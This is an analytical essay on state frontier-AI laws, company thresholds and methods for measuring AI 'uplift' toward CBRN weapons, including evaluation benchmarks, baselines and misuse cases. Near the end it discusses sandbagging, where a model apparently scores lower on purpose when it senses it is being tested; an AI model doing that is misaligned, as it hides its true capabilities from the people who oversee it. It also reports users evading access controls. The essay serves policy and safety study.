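California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

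New York's original act used a different term for the harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how a later amendment replaced it with California's term.

None of the three laws defines "expert-level". The most natural reading is that the help must be as good as an expert would give, whoever receives it. On this reading, a model that only explained undergraduate material could fall outside the definition even if its explanations made novices more dangerous. A court might instead judge the help by its effect and call it expert-level if it got a novice as far as an expert's advice would have.

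The weapons clause covers creating and releasing weapons but not acquiring them. Helping a thief work out how to get a finished weapon would therefore seem to fall outside it, even though the 2023 definition listed access to existing weapons first. If a model stole the weapon by itself, the clause on unsupervised crimes, which includes theft, could apply.

The state laws set a much lower threshold for harm than the developers' policies do. A chemical attack that killed 12 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the states' definitions but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts in the thousands. Anthropic does not use the statutory meaning of "catastrophic risk" and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so its scaling policy does not include all of its commitments.

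All three laws exclude information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This works as a baseline, so a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same material but not to a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion is harder to apply when the material is public but scattered. If a model collects facts from 40 papers and fits them to one user's situation, each fact is public but the finished answer is not, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the form is substantially similar. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies when somebody posts a chatbot's answers on an ordinary website.

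Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations count as frontier models, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have heavier duties. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

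### What the states require

No state forbids developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. State law defines that risk but leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets these thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. It must also follow that framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

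In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The penalties give a framework's promises some legal force, but they also give developers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is hard to break. New York's law counters this slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* each topic, whereas California's requires them only to describe how they *approach* it.

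Illinois requires audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither of the other states does. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. But the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. If the developer has chosen a poor threshold and applied it faithfully, the auditor could still find full compliance.

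The duty to report incidents will rarely give early warning of a weapons attempt. In all three states, a weapons case becomes a "critical safety incident" when a catastrophic risk has come about and caused harm. If a developer discovered that a user had spent a month getting expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the police arrested the user before anybody was hurt, the developer would apparently have no critical safety incident to report under this part of the definition. The other parts cover death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, and models that deceive their developers.

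### A model that helps only trained people

A model that saves a small team of trained microbiologists a year of work on a known biological weapon, but doesn't help biology graduates make progress on one, can fail to meet either of OpenAI's two thresholds or either of Anthropic's.

Under SB 53, the team's training does not matter. The help is probably expert-level, since specialists find it useful. The model poses a catastrophic risk if public sources do not already offer this help in a similar form and it would materially contribute to an attack that hurts more than 50 people. This is probably true even if the team would have finished without the model a year later, because the definition requires only a material contribution.

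The answer is less certain under the EU code. The microbiologists have already overcome most of the barriers to entry, and saving a year would not make the weapon more harmful, so neither test clearly applies. The Commission could argue that a year of work is itself a barrier, or that the two tests only illustrate a broader risk of enabling attacks. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer could dispute them.

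The result reverses if the model instead saves no time but raises the likely number of casualties from 10 to 40. The attack is still too small for SB 53, but the code sets no minimum size, and its second test describes this kind of increase in impact.

In California, a large developer would have to treat the model as the developer's own framework prescribes, so the outcome depends largely on whether that framework has a threshold that covers trained users. A signatory to the EU code would have to assess CBRN risk before the release in any case, though the uncertain wording could change its conclusion.

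### What regulators can see

A European official who received such assessments from several companies would have trouble comparing them. GovAI finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different baselines, two of them could correctly report different amounts of uplift for equally capable models.

GovAI's second finding is that evaluations have concentrated on the standard product and covered trusted-access programs less consistently. In these programs, a developer gives vetted users a less restricted version of a model. This matters for the microbiologists, because people vetted for biological work will often be trained scientists. A developer that tests whether novices can misuse its public chatbot learns little about what a dishonest specialist could do with the less restricted version.

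The third problem is that regulators have limited visibility, both before and after release, into how companies monitor their models for biological risk, who is told about a worrying finding and what the company then does. American regulators will have similarly limited visibility if they rely on incident reports that developers have to file only after harm occurs.

GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its five priorities are to evaluate trusted-access deployments, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, report how well safeguards withstand biological misuse, tie each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format. A standard format would be the easiest to adopt, but it would solve only part of the problem because companies could still measure uplift against different baselines. Illinois has taken a small step toward standard reporting by requiring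 machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. The EU's AI Office would have to issue new guidance or revise the code to put some of GovAI's proposals into effect.

### The dispute over "weaponization"

The laws define particular risks but do not say when an AI system has become a weapon. Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that American security policy has no settled definition of "AI weaponization" and has used computing power as a substitute. Officials wrote rules about chips and computing operations because these are easy to count, but the rules came to match poorly with the harm they were supposed to prevent.

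Gupta and Reddie's main example is a January 2025 federal framework that would have controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie think officials could drop it so easily because nobody had specified which weapons risks it addressed, so nobody had to show that those risks had gone away. The change of administration would by itself explain much of the reversal, though a clearer definition might have made it harder to justify.

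They also argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Ukraine's military uses targeting models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, so a rule that starts at 10^26 operations will not cover them.

Gupta and Reddie propose to define weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially facilitate any of these effects. "Intentional employment" covers people who misuse a system on purpose. "Objective immediate capability" covers systems that are dangerous whatever their developers intended, because intent is hard to prove and establishing it comes too late to prevent harm. A system "materially facilitates" harm if it reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker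 needs, so the microbiologists' model would qualify.

The capability must be immediate or need only trivial modification, a limit meant to protect ordinary research. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets does not count. The emphasis on effects comes from international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), under which states review new weapons by their foreseeable use and effects as well as their physical form.

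The "or" between intention and capability is a problem because a general-purpose model could count as "weaponized" on capability alone, before anyone has used it for harm and even if its safeguards never fail. Shevlane and colleagues call such a model "highly dangerous", which describes an unused capability better.

The definition is also broad. It sets no minimum harm, and the clause on asymmetric advantage could cover logistics software that injures nobody. Whether a modification is "trivial" depends on who makes it, and more modifications become trivial as tools improve. International humanitarian law mainly governs how states and armed groups fight, so it fits a targeting system much better than a chatbot that a lone attacker consults in peacetime.

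A company can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training begins, a practical advantage that capability tests lack. California's lawmakers want to keep that advantage, so when the Department of Technology reviews who counts as a frontier developer, it must consider whether a company could determine its own status before it starts to train or deploy a model. The state laws already combine the two approaches, using computing power to define which models they cover and a description of harm to define what developers must look for. Gupta and Reddie's criticism still applies to the use of computing power, since none of the three laws would cover a small specialised model that gave expert-level help with a weapon.

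## What must be specified before help counts as uplift

Company policies and state laws both depend on how much a model helps someone who wants a weapon. But nobody can check the claim "this model gives uplift" unless it specifies who the attacker is, what they would have had without the model, which weapon is involved, how much of the work the help covers and how large the effect is. Two evaluators could specify these differently, reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right.

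### The five parts of a claim

Suppose an evaluator reports a study in which biology graduates with three months and a small budget attempt harmless stand-ins for the first two of five stages in making a known weapon. 10% succeed with only the tools that existed in 2021, and 20% succeed when they also have the model (these numbers are invented).

The same model would give different attackers different amounts of uplift. The measured uplift would be close to zero for experienced microbiologists if nearly all of them succeeded without the model, and for people who had never studied science if nearly all of them failed even with it. Uplift is largest for people who have most of what the task requires but lack what the model can supply. Time and money can matter as much as training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on how developers test for dangerous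 capabilities, suggests that evaluators who set up a human comparison consider the participants' expertise, time allowance and incentives, and whether they may use outside resources.

The weapon matters because different weapons require different work, and even two biological weapons may demand different skills. Reflection, a company that released its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) in 2026, ran a trial with human participants that covered a single pathogen. The company warns in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the results may not generalise to other biological threats.

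The help in the invented example covers only two of the five stages, so the result doesn't show whether the graduates would get further. Evaluators often concentrate on a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most people. This saves effort, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the experts may pick the wrong step, and a model that fails the test could then still help in ways nobody evaluated. Evaluators also tend to test one model at a time, while an attacker could use two models with complementary strengths.

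The effect could be a higher rate of success, a shorter time, a lower cost or a more harmful weapon. OpenAI asks whether existing tools could already produce an outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A weapon that governments have had for decades can therefore count as new when a small group becomes able to afford it. OpenAI's description of nuclear risk also includes significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected.

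Some people use "uplift" for harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it, in a chapter on cyberattacks, as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. The company's investigators look at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This definition suits finished cases but would be no use for a threshold, which has to work before any harm occurs.

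### Help that a person can act on

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues wrote about "actionable instructions" for building a weapon but did not define the term. A harmless task, such as replacing a car's clutch, shows what the term has to cover.

The instructions have to be correct. A beginner cannot spot the one wrong step among twenty, and that step may undo the other nineteen. A mistake stated confidently can even leave the beginner worse off than having no instructions, so uplift can be negative. The instructions also have to be specific. "Remove the gearbox" is correct, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the gearbox is attached.

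Evaluators cannot judge whether help is actionable until they have decided who receives it. A workshop manual is correct and specific, and a mechanic can act on it, but most beginners would still fail because using it requires a lift, some special tools and a mechanic's feel for how tight a bolt should be.

Then a bolt snaps. The manual does not cover this, and the beginner describes the problem badly because they do not know which details matter. An experienced friend on the phone could ask a question or two, work out what happened and suggest a fix that uses the tools in the garage. Chatbots probably differ most from books and search engines in that a person can describe a mistake to them and get an answer about it.

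Correcting mistakes is also difficult to test. A written exam can check whether a model's answers are correct and, if the questions are detailed enough, whether they are specific. Exams about laboratory troubleshooting come closer to testing correction, but an expert has written the description of the problem, so the model does not have to work from a confused description. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly cautions that its exam results do not directly measure how much a model improves a user's performance in the laboratory.

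### Ratios, differences and expected harm

Let *p*₀ be the probability that an attacker succeeds without the model and *p*₁ the probability with it. An evaluator can express uplift as a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, or as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the difference in performance between people with a model and people with only conventional resources is a direct measure of uplift.

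The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and another raises a different attacker's chance from 30% to 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The first model has the higher ratio, 3 compared with 2, but it raises the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, while the second raises it by 30.

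Neither measure is enough to estimate harm, because harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

If there are ten attempts in a decade and each success kills 10,000 people, the first model raises the expected toll from 100 deaths to 300, and the second raises it from 30,000 to 60,000. If the first model helped only with a weapon that killed 50 people, the ratio would still be 3, but the expected toll would rise only from 0.5 deaths to 1.5.

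A model may also change the number of attempts. Steph Guerra, a biologist interviewed by RAND (2026), describes bioweapons uplift as help that lowers "technical, operational, or motivational barriers". A person who thought a project was hopeless might start it after a model made it look feasible. If the first model doubled the number of attempts to 20 and tripled the chance of success, the expected toll would rise from 100 to 600, and half of that total would come from people who would not otherwise have tried. A trial cannot detect these extra attempts, because the organisers tell every participant to make an attempt.

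When the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same, the difference between attackers' chances of success with and without the model determines how many extra deaths to expect, so it is usually the better guide to a decision. The ratio of those chances is useful when nobody knows the starting level. If a model triples every attacker's chance of success, it triples the expected harm, whatever that harm was. But the ratio is undefined when nobody can succeed without the model, which may be the most worrying case.

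Small probabilities are also hard to measure. If an evaluator ran the first example as a trial with 50 people in each group, then about four times out of five nobody in either group would succeed, and the trial would show no uplift even though the model had tripled the risk.

### How gains multiply across stages

A weapons project has several stages, and a person has to get through all of them. Suppose there are five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Making each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole project 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

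Coverage therefore has a large effect. If the model helped with only one of the five stages, raising it from 50% to 70%, the chance of finishing would go from 3.1% to 4.4%. A test of that stage alone would give the same result whether the model helped with one stage or all five.

If one stage is impossible, the overall chance of success is zero, and improving the other four changes nothing. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance at each of four stages and no chance at the fifth. A model that gives this attacker even a 10% chance at the fifth stage raises the overall chance from zero to 2.4%. Evaluators therefore look for bottlenecks, and a model that is mediocre in most respects could still matter if it helps with one.

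Real stages are not independent, however, so multiplying their success rates can err in either direction. The same person usually carries out several stages, and someone who is careful in one will probably be careful in the next. In the extreme case, half of all attackers would succeed at every stage and the rest would fail at every stage. Each stage would still have a 50% success rate, but half of the attackers would finish, compared with the 3.1% that multiplication gives. If a model raised the share who succeed to 70%, overall success would rise by a factor of 1.4, with no compounding across stages.

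Attackers can also retry a failed stage. With up to three attempts at each stage, the chance of finishing rises to 51% if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and to 87% if each has a 70% chance. The model's help then multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.7 instead of 5.4. This assumes that attackers can tell when a stage has failed and have the resources to repeat it.

Undetected mistakes have the opposite effect. Evaluators who test each stage separately normally give participants sound material to start from, but an attacker has to use whatever the previous stage produced, and a flaw in it may not show until much later. Multiplying the separate results would then overstate the chance of finishing, with or without the model. It is safer to treat the multiplication as a reason to test long sequences than as an estimate of anyone's real chances.

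### Fixed and moving baselines

The starting probability depends on what the attacker has without the model. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021 and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is fixed at 2023, but Anthropic's already includes some help from AI.

Reflection uses a moving baseline. Under what it calls a marginal risk framework, it assesses how much risk its model Beam adds, given the other models already available. It compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models, and it gives its lowest risk rating only if a model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". In its trial, ten people used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and nobody worked without a model. The trial can show whether Beam helps people more than Kimi K3 does, but not how much either model helps compared with a search engine.

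The percentages in the table are invented to show how much the choice can matter. In this example, 10% of attackers would succeed at some task with a new model.

| What attackers have without the new model | Who uses this baseline | Success without it | Success with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI, for known weapons | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic, for novel weapons | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | 6 points |
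| Comparable open-weight models of today | Reflection | 9% | 10% | 1.1 | 1 point |

A good argument for a moving baseline is that developers should base decisions on what those decisions can change. If the developer in the table withheld its model, attackers would use an existing open-weight one, and their success rate would fall from 10% to 9% rather than back to 2%. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the increase from 2% to 9% may be permanent.

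A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. An evaluator cannot easily give volunteers the internet of 2021, because search engines now include AI-written answers and many volunteers have already learned from chatbots. OpenAI's wording also assumes *unlimited* access to the older tools. Real novices may not be able to pay for every journal and program, so the imaginary person in the baseline is better equipped than most of them, and uplift looks smaller than it would be for a typical novice.

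The main argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases compound. Suppose a developer releases five models in succession, each of which makes an attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the one before. By the fifth release, the attacker is 5.4 times as likely to succeed as before the first. A fixed baseline would show that whole increase, while someone who compares each model only with its predecessor will see a modest increase every time and may never find a reason to stop.

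According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may accept a modest improvement over an earlier model without further tests if both models seem far from any dangerous threshold. The Forum warns that this becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small benchmark gain could represent meaningful progress towards it. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a rise in performance, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment. That should catch small gains that add up across releases if developers count from the last full assessment, but if they count from the last release, each step of 1.4 can still pass without triggering one.

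A moving baseline also makes careless releases easier to justify. Once one company has released a dangerous open-weight model, the next can release an equally dangerous one and correctly report that it adds almost nothing. This justification is weaker when the comparison is with a rival's safeguarded product, because the rival can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. It also depends on how well someone assessed the older model. If nobody did, showing that the new model is about as safe doesn't establish how dangerous either one is.

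Developers can reasonably use a fixed baseline to decide whether a capability calls for safeguards, and a moving one to estimate what a particular release would change. Anthropic comes close to this. It uses a 2023 baseline, but also argues that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe. The danger in using both kinds of baseline is that a developer might admit that a model has crossed a threshold, then use the moving baseline as an excuse for doing nothing.

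### The scientists in Anthropic's report

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases that allow a rough comparison between real users and the attackers described in its thresholds. All five involved research on pathogens or toxins that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and the users had bypassed controls that block access from countries Anthropic does not serve.

The users in the five cases were working scientists. One case involved a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions. In another, a single researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, over several weeks. The third involved a reseller with a dozen customers, the fourth a researcher with state support, and the fifth a researcher working for a national programme. Anthropic withheld the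 names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that any of these people intended harm.

None of them resembles the novice developers have focused on. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because tests had shown that those models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about current models, and it has restricted a wider range of biological requests on the most recent ones.

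The kind of help also differed from what a novice would need. In the reseller case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. A trained scientist could have written one anyway, so an evaluator might find no uplift in success rates but would find a good deal in working time. The researcher who sent thousands of messages used Claude for tasks such as planning studies and analysing data. Safeguards had confined this person to weaker models, and according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and that Claude had not done expert-level biology.

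These cases are weak evidence about who is likely to attack. The users had to hide their countries to get service from Anthropic, so the concealment does not show that they wanted weapons. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company identified about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. The company could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, so that figure is not a count of attempted attacks.

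Novices may also be missing from the cases because the models refused them immediately, leaving no long conversation for investigators to study. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and expects its safeguards to block such requests. The cases show that trained people use these models for research that could be dangerous, but they are weak evidence of how many untrained people have tried.

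They also complicate the idea of "the attacker". Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In such a programme, the person using the model may have the training but no harmful intent, while the intent lies with an official who never uses it. An evaluator who assumes one person has both will find it hard to say whose skills to test.

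### Materials and skilled hands

One objection to the idea of uplift applies whichever baseline an evaluator chooses. Making a weapon requires obtaining materials and doing skilled work by hand. People learn such work through practice, and a written explanation, however good, doesn't give them manual skill or a laboratory. According to this objection, at least one of the five stages is close to impossible for an untrained person, so better information about the others leaves the overall chance of success close to zero.

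Some evidence supports this objection. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that for now every conceivable way to release an AI-designed virus requires hands-on work by a trained technician. The researcher adds that automation of this laboratory work remains poor and expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s. Anthropic's findings about cyberattacks, which require no laboratory, also fit the objection. Its investigators report that AI has already closed much of the gap between individual hackers and well-funded state operations.

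But the objection applies much more strongly to a lone novice than to other attackers. An article in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the relevant practical skills and notes that many laboratories around the world have suitable equipment. The handwork is not impossible for these workers, but they may lack the knowledge to plan a project or solve an unfamiliar problem, which a model might supply. Most of them would never want to harm anyone, but a group that did would need to recruit or deceive only a few.

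Better information can also reduce the amount of physical work. A War on the Rocks article gives the example of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common task in medicine. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked, so one person could not make meaningful progress in a year. By 2025 about half of the designs worked, and a small team could make progress cheaply. Each test still required the same laboratory skills, but far fewer tests were needed. These gains came mainly from specialised biological tools, which developers build with far fewer resources than a leading chatbot requires. Evaluators of a chatbot therefore have to decide whether the attacker in the baseline already has such tools.

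In her interview with RAND, Guerra worries that AI and better biotechnology will allow more people to gain the expertise needed to make a dangerous virus. On this view, people can acquire the practical skill through training, and AI tutoring might shorten that training. This is plausible, though the largest laboratory trial so far gives it little support. Guerra also treats help with getting around controls on materials as a separate category of AI risk, so access to materials may also depend partly on what an attacker knows.

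Uplift trials cannot measure how strong the physical barriers are, because the organisers have to remove some of them. The Frontier Model Forum observes that participants receive a clear goal and, where the study needs them, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A trial can measure what a model adds once somebody has these things. To estimate risk from that result, an evaluator also needs to know how many attackers would obtain them.

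## Tests of the model on its own

Evaluators get most of their evidence about dangerous capabilities by giving a model questions or tasks and scoring the results, with no human participants. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with people as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and argues that they cannot replace tests of the model. A developer that releases several models a year could hardly run a laboratory trial on each one. But an uplift threshold concerns what a person can do with the model, so a score from the model alone is indirect evidence of uplift.

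### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The simplest test is a written exam. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Marshall and colleagues, researchers widely adopted the biology part as a stand-in for how useful a model would be to malicious people. They also used it to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. If unlearning works, the model's score should fall to about the level of random guessing.

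WMDP is now mostly of historical interest. It does not appear among the biological tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), or among the knowledge tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that autumn on OpenAI's newest flagship model. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and to repeat on every new model. But recognising the right answer among several is easier than producing it unprompted, and a model can answer many factual questions correctly without being able to identify which fact matters when an experiment fails.

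The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) comes closer to measuring that second skill. It tests whether a model can help troubleshoot virology laboratory methods that have both good and harmful uses, and it compares models with human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. That is roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of two months earlier, and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain much of the original score.

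GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost three times as high as the experts, but this does not mean it is three times as good at virology. The experts missed nearly four questions in five, so the questions must be very hard or very specialised, which gives a model trained on a wide range of texts an advantage over a person who knows one specialty well. The test also leaves out laboratory work, which those experts can do, and does not involve a user. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice to participants in a 2025 laboratory trial.

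A model can also do well on any exam by recalling answers from its training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which OpenAI tried to avoid this problem. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have looked them up. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. With only 21 results, however, a few lucky predictions could change the score considerably.

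### Agents and expert testers

A weapons project would involve long stretches of work in which each step depends on the last, and an exam tests very little of this. Evaluators can test it by running the model as an agent, a system that uses tools and carries out many steps without waiting for a person. They give the agent a proxy task, which is a harmless or less harmful substitute for making a weapon.

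In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, for example, an agent reads scientific papers about a specialised biological AI tool and tries to reproduce the tool independently. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes exceeding the published baseline. Developing such a tool is ordinary research, but the result matters for weapons because a person who could not build one might get a general-purpose model to do it.

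Sequitur Research used another proxy task to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, the model worked with three benign organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. To apply the result to a real weapon, an evaluator has to assume that the harmless organism resembles the dangerous one in the ways that matter, and that the simulation resembles a laboratory. If either assumption is wrong, the test can overstate or understate the model's ability. For example, the harmless organism may be easier to work with because scientists have published more about it, or the simulation may count mistakes as failures when a person at the bench would notice and correct them.

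Expert red-teaming is less standardised. Specialists question the model by hand and follow up on worrying answers, so they can find abilities that no exam question was written to test. SecureBio's virologists used this method to examine GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge and how readily it answered high-risk questions. Expert judgements are hard to reproduce because another group might ask different questions and come away more or less worried. A virologist also knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so a model that is useful to the red team may be much less useful to a novice.

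### Why low scores carry more weight

To guide novices through making a biological weapon, a model has to know a good deal of biology. An evaluator can therefore rule out the capability if test scores show that the model clearly lacks that knowledge. A high score doesn't establish the capability, because the model might still explain the biology badly, miss a user's mistakes or fail at a step that no test covered. Even perfect guidance might not be enough for a user without a laboratory.

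Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Suppose also that 95% of models with the capability would pass a certain test, as would 60% of models without it. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops from 20% to 3%, whereas if it passes, the chance rises only to 28%.

The argument that a low score shows a model is not dangerous assumes that testers drew out the model's best performance. If their methods are so poor that only 50% of dangerous models pass, along with 40% of the others, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 17%. The test must also measure a skill that the attacker needs from the model. A model that is useless at troubleshooting cannot do much for a biology graduate whose experiments keep failing, but it might still help a trained virologist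 who can troubleshoot without it. So a low score may be enough to show that a model does not meet a threshold about novices, while providing little evidence about a threshold for expert teams.

This logic works only while some models still fail. A test is saturated when nearly every new model does well on it. If all of the dangerous models in the example pass, and so do 98% of the harmless ones, a pass leaves the evaluator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. A failure would still be reassuring, but evaluators hardly ever see one. Anthropic was in roughly this position when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

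The VCT can still rank models, since a score of 61% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But developers can no longer use it to argue that a model is worse than a specialist at this kind of problem when the model scores nearly three times the expert baseline. A test can therefore stop being useful for ruling out a capability long before any model gets full marks.

Evaluators usually respond by writing harder tests. SecureBio's World-Class Biology covers highly specialised knowledge, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on it than GPT-6 Astra had. A test this hard might help show that a model is below the threshold for novel weapons, which requires the model to be useful to experts. It helps much less with the threshold for known weapons, because a biology graduate does not need such specialised knowledge. A model could score poorly on the test and still provide all the knowledge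 that this user lacks.

### How test conditions move scores

Testers usually have to switch off some of a model's protections to see its full ability. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the filters that block potentially hazardous biological requests before the model can answer them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also gave SecureBio a version with the safeguards inside the model removed. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do this, and the developer also decides how long the testing can last. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Eighteen days is a reasonable length for a round of testing, but users will have much longer to find out what the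 model can do after its release.

Tools affect the score as well. OpenAI first reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology in a test run by SecureBio. On 30 October 2026 it corrected the figure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to 59.2%. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, the first score came from a run with web search, while the models in the comparison did not have it.

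The difference of 2.4 points is small, but so are the differences between successive models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by only about three points on the VCT, so an error of this size could hide most of a real improvement, or make little or no improvement look like a real one. It is less clear which score better measures danger. Testing without web search makes the comparison between models fair, but a real attacker would have web search, so the higher, "wrong" score may be closer to what the model could contribute in practice. A developer that wants to rule out a capability should probably use the higher score.

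Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to allow. OpenAI scores one of its biological tests by taking the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. If the model gets a question right half the time and spreads its errors over several wrong answers, its most frequent answer will nearly always be correct. Repetition does not help where the model is consistently wrong, so the method is a fair way to find out what the model knows, even though few users would ask the same question 32 times.

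A model might also do worse on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This is a greater concern if the model can tell that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while its scores on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold in biology fell slightly. He worries that the two may be connected, although he says he is more worried about sandbagging in general than about these scores. A drop this small could also have an ordinary cause, such as chance or a change in training. OpenAI rated the model High anyway. Sandbagging would matter more at the Critical threshold, because developers still rely on low scores to show that a model has not reached it.

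### GPT-Rosalind-6 and its refusals

A model gets no marks for a question it declines, even though it may know the answer. OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 shows how much this can matter. The model is for biology and drug development, and only organisations OpenAI approves can use it. OpenAI made the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further. According to Infobae's report on the system card, GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or new fine-tuning. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

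OpenAI gave both models a test of biological-risk knowledge that it had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. The two models have identical weights, so the 15-point gap does not reflect a difference in knowledge of biological risk.

Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse removes most of the gap, giving about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are rough because the scores come from the most frequent of 32 answers, while the refusal rates may come from individual attempts. Still, the figures are close enough to suggest that the two models differ on this test mainly in how often they refuse.

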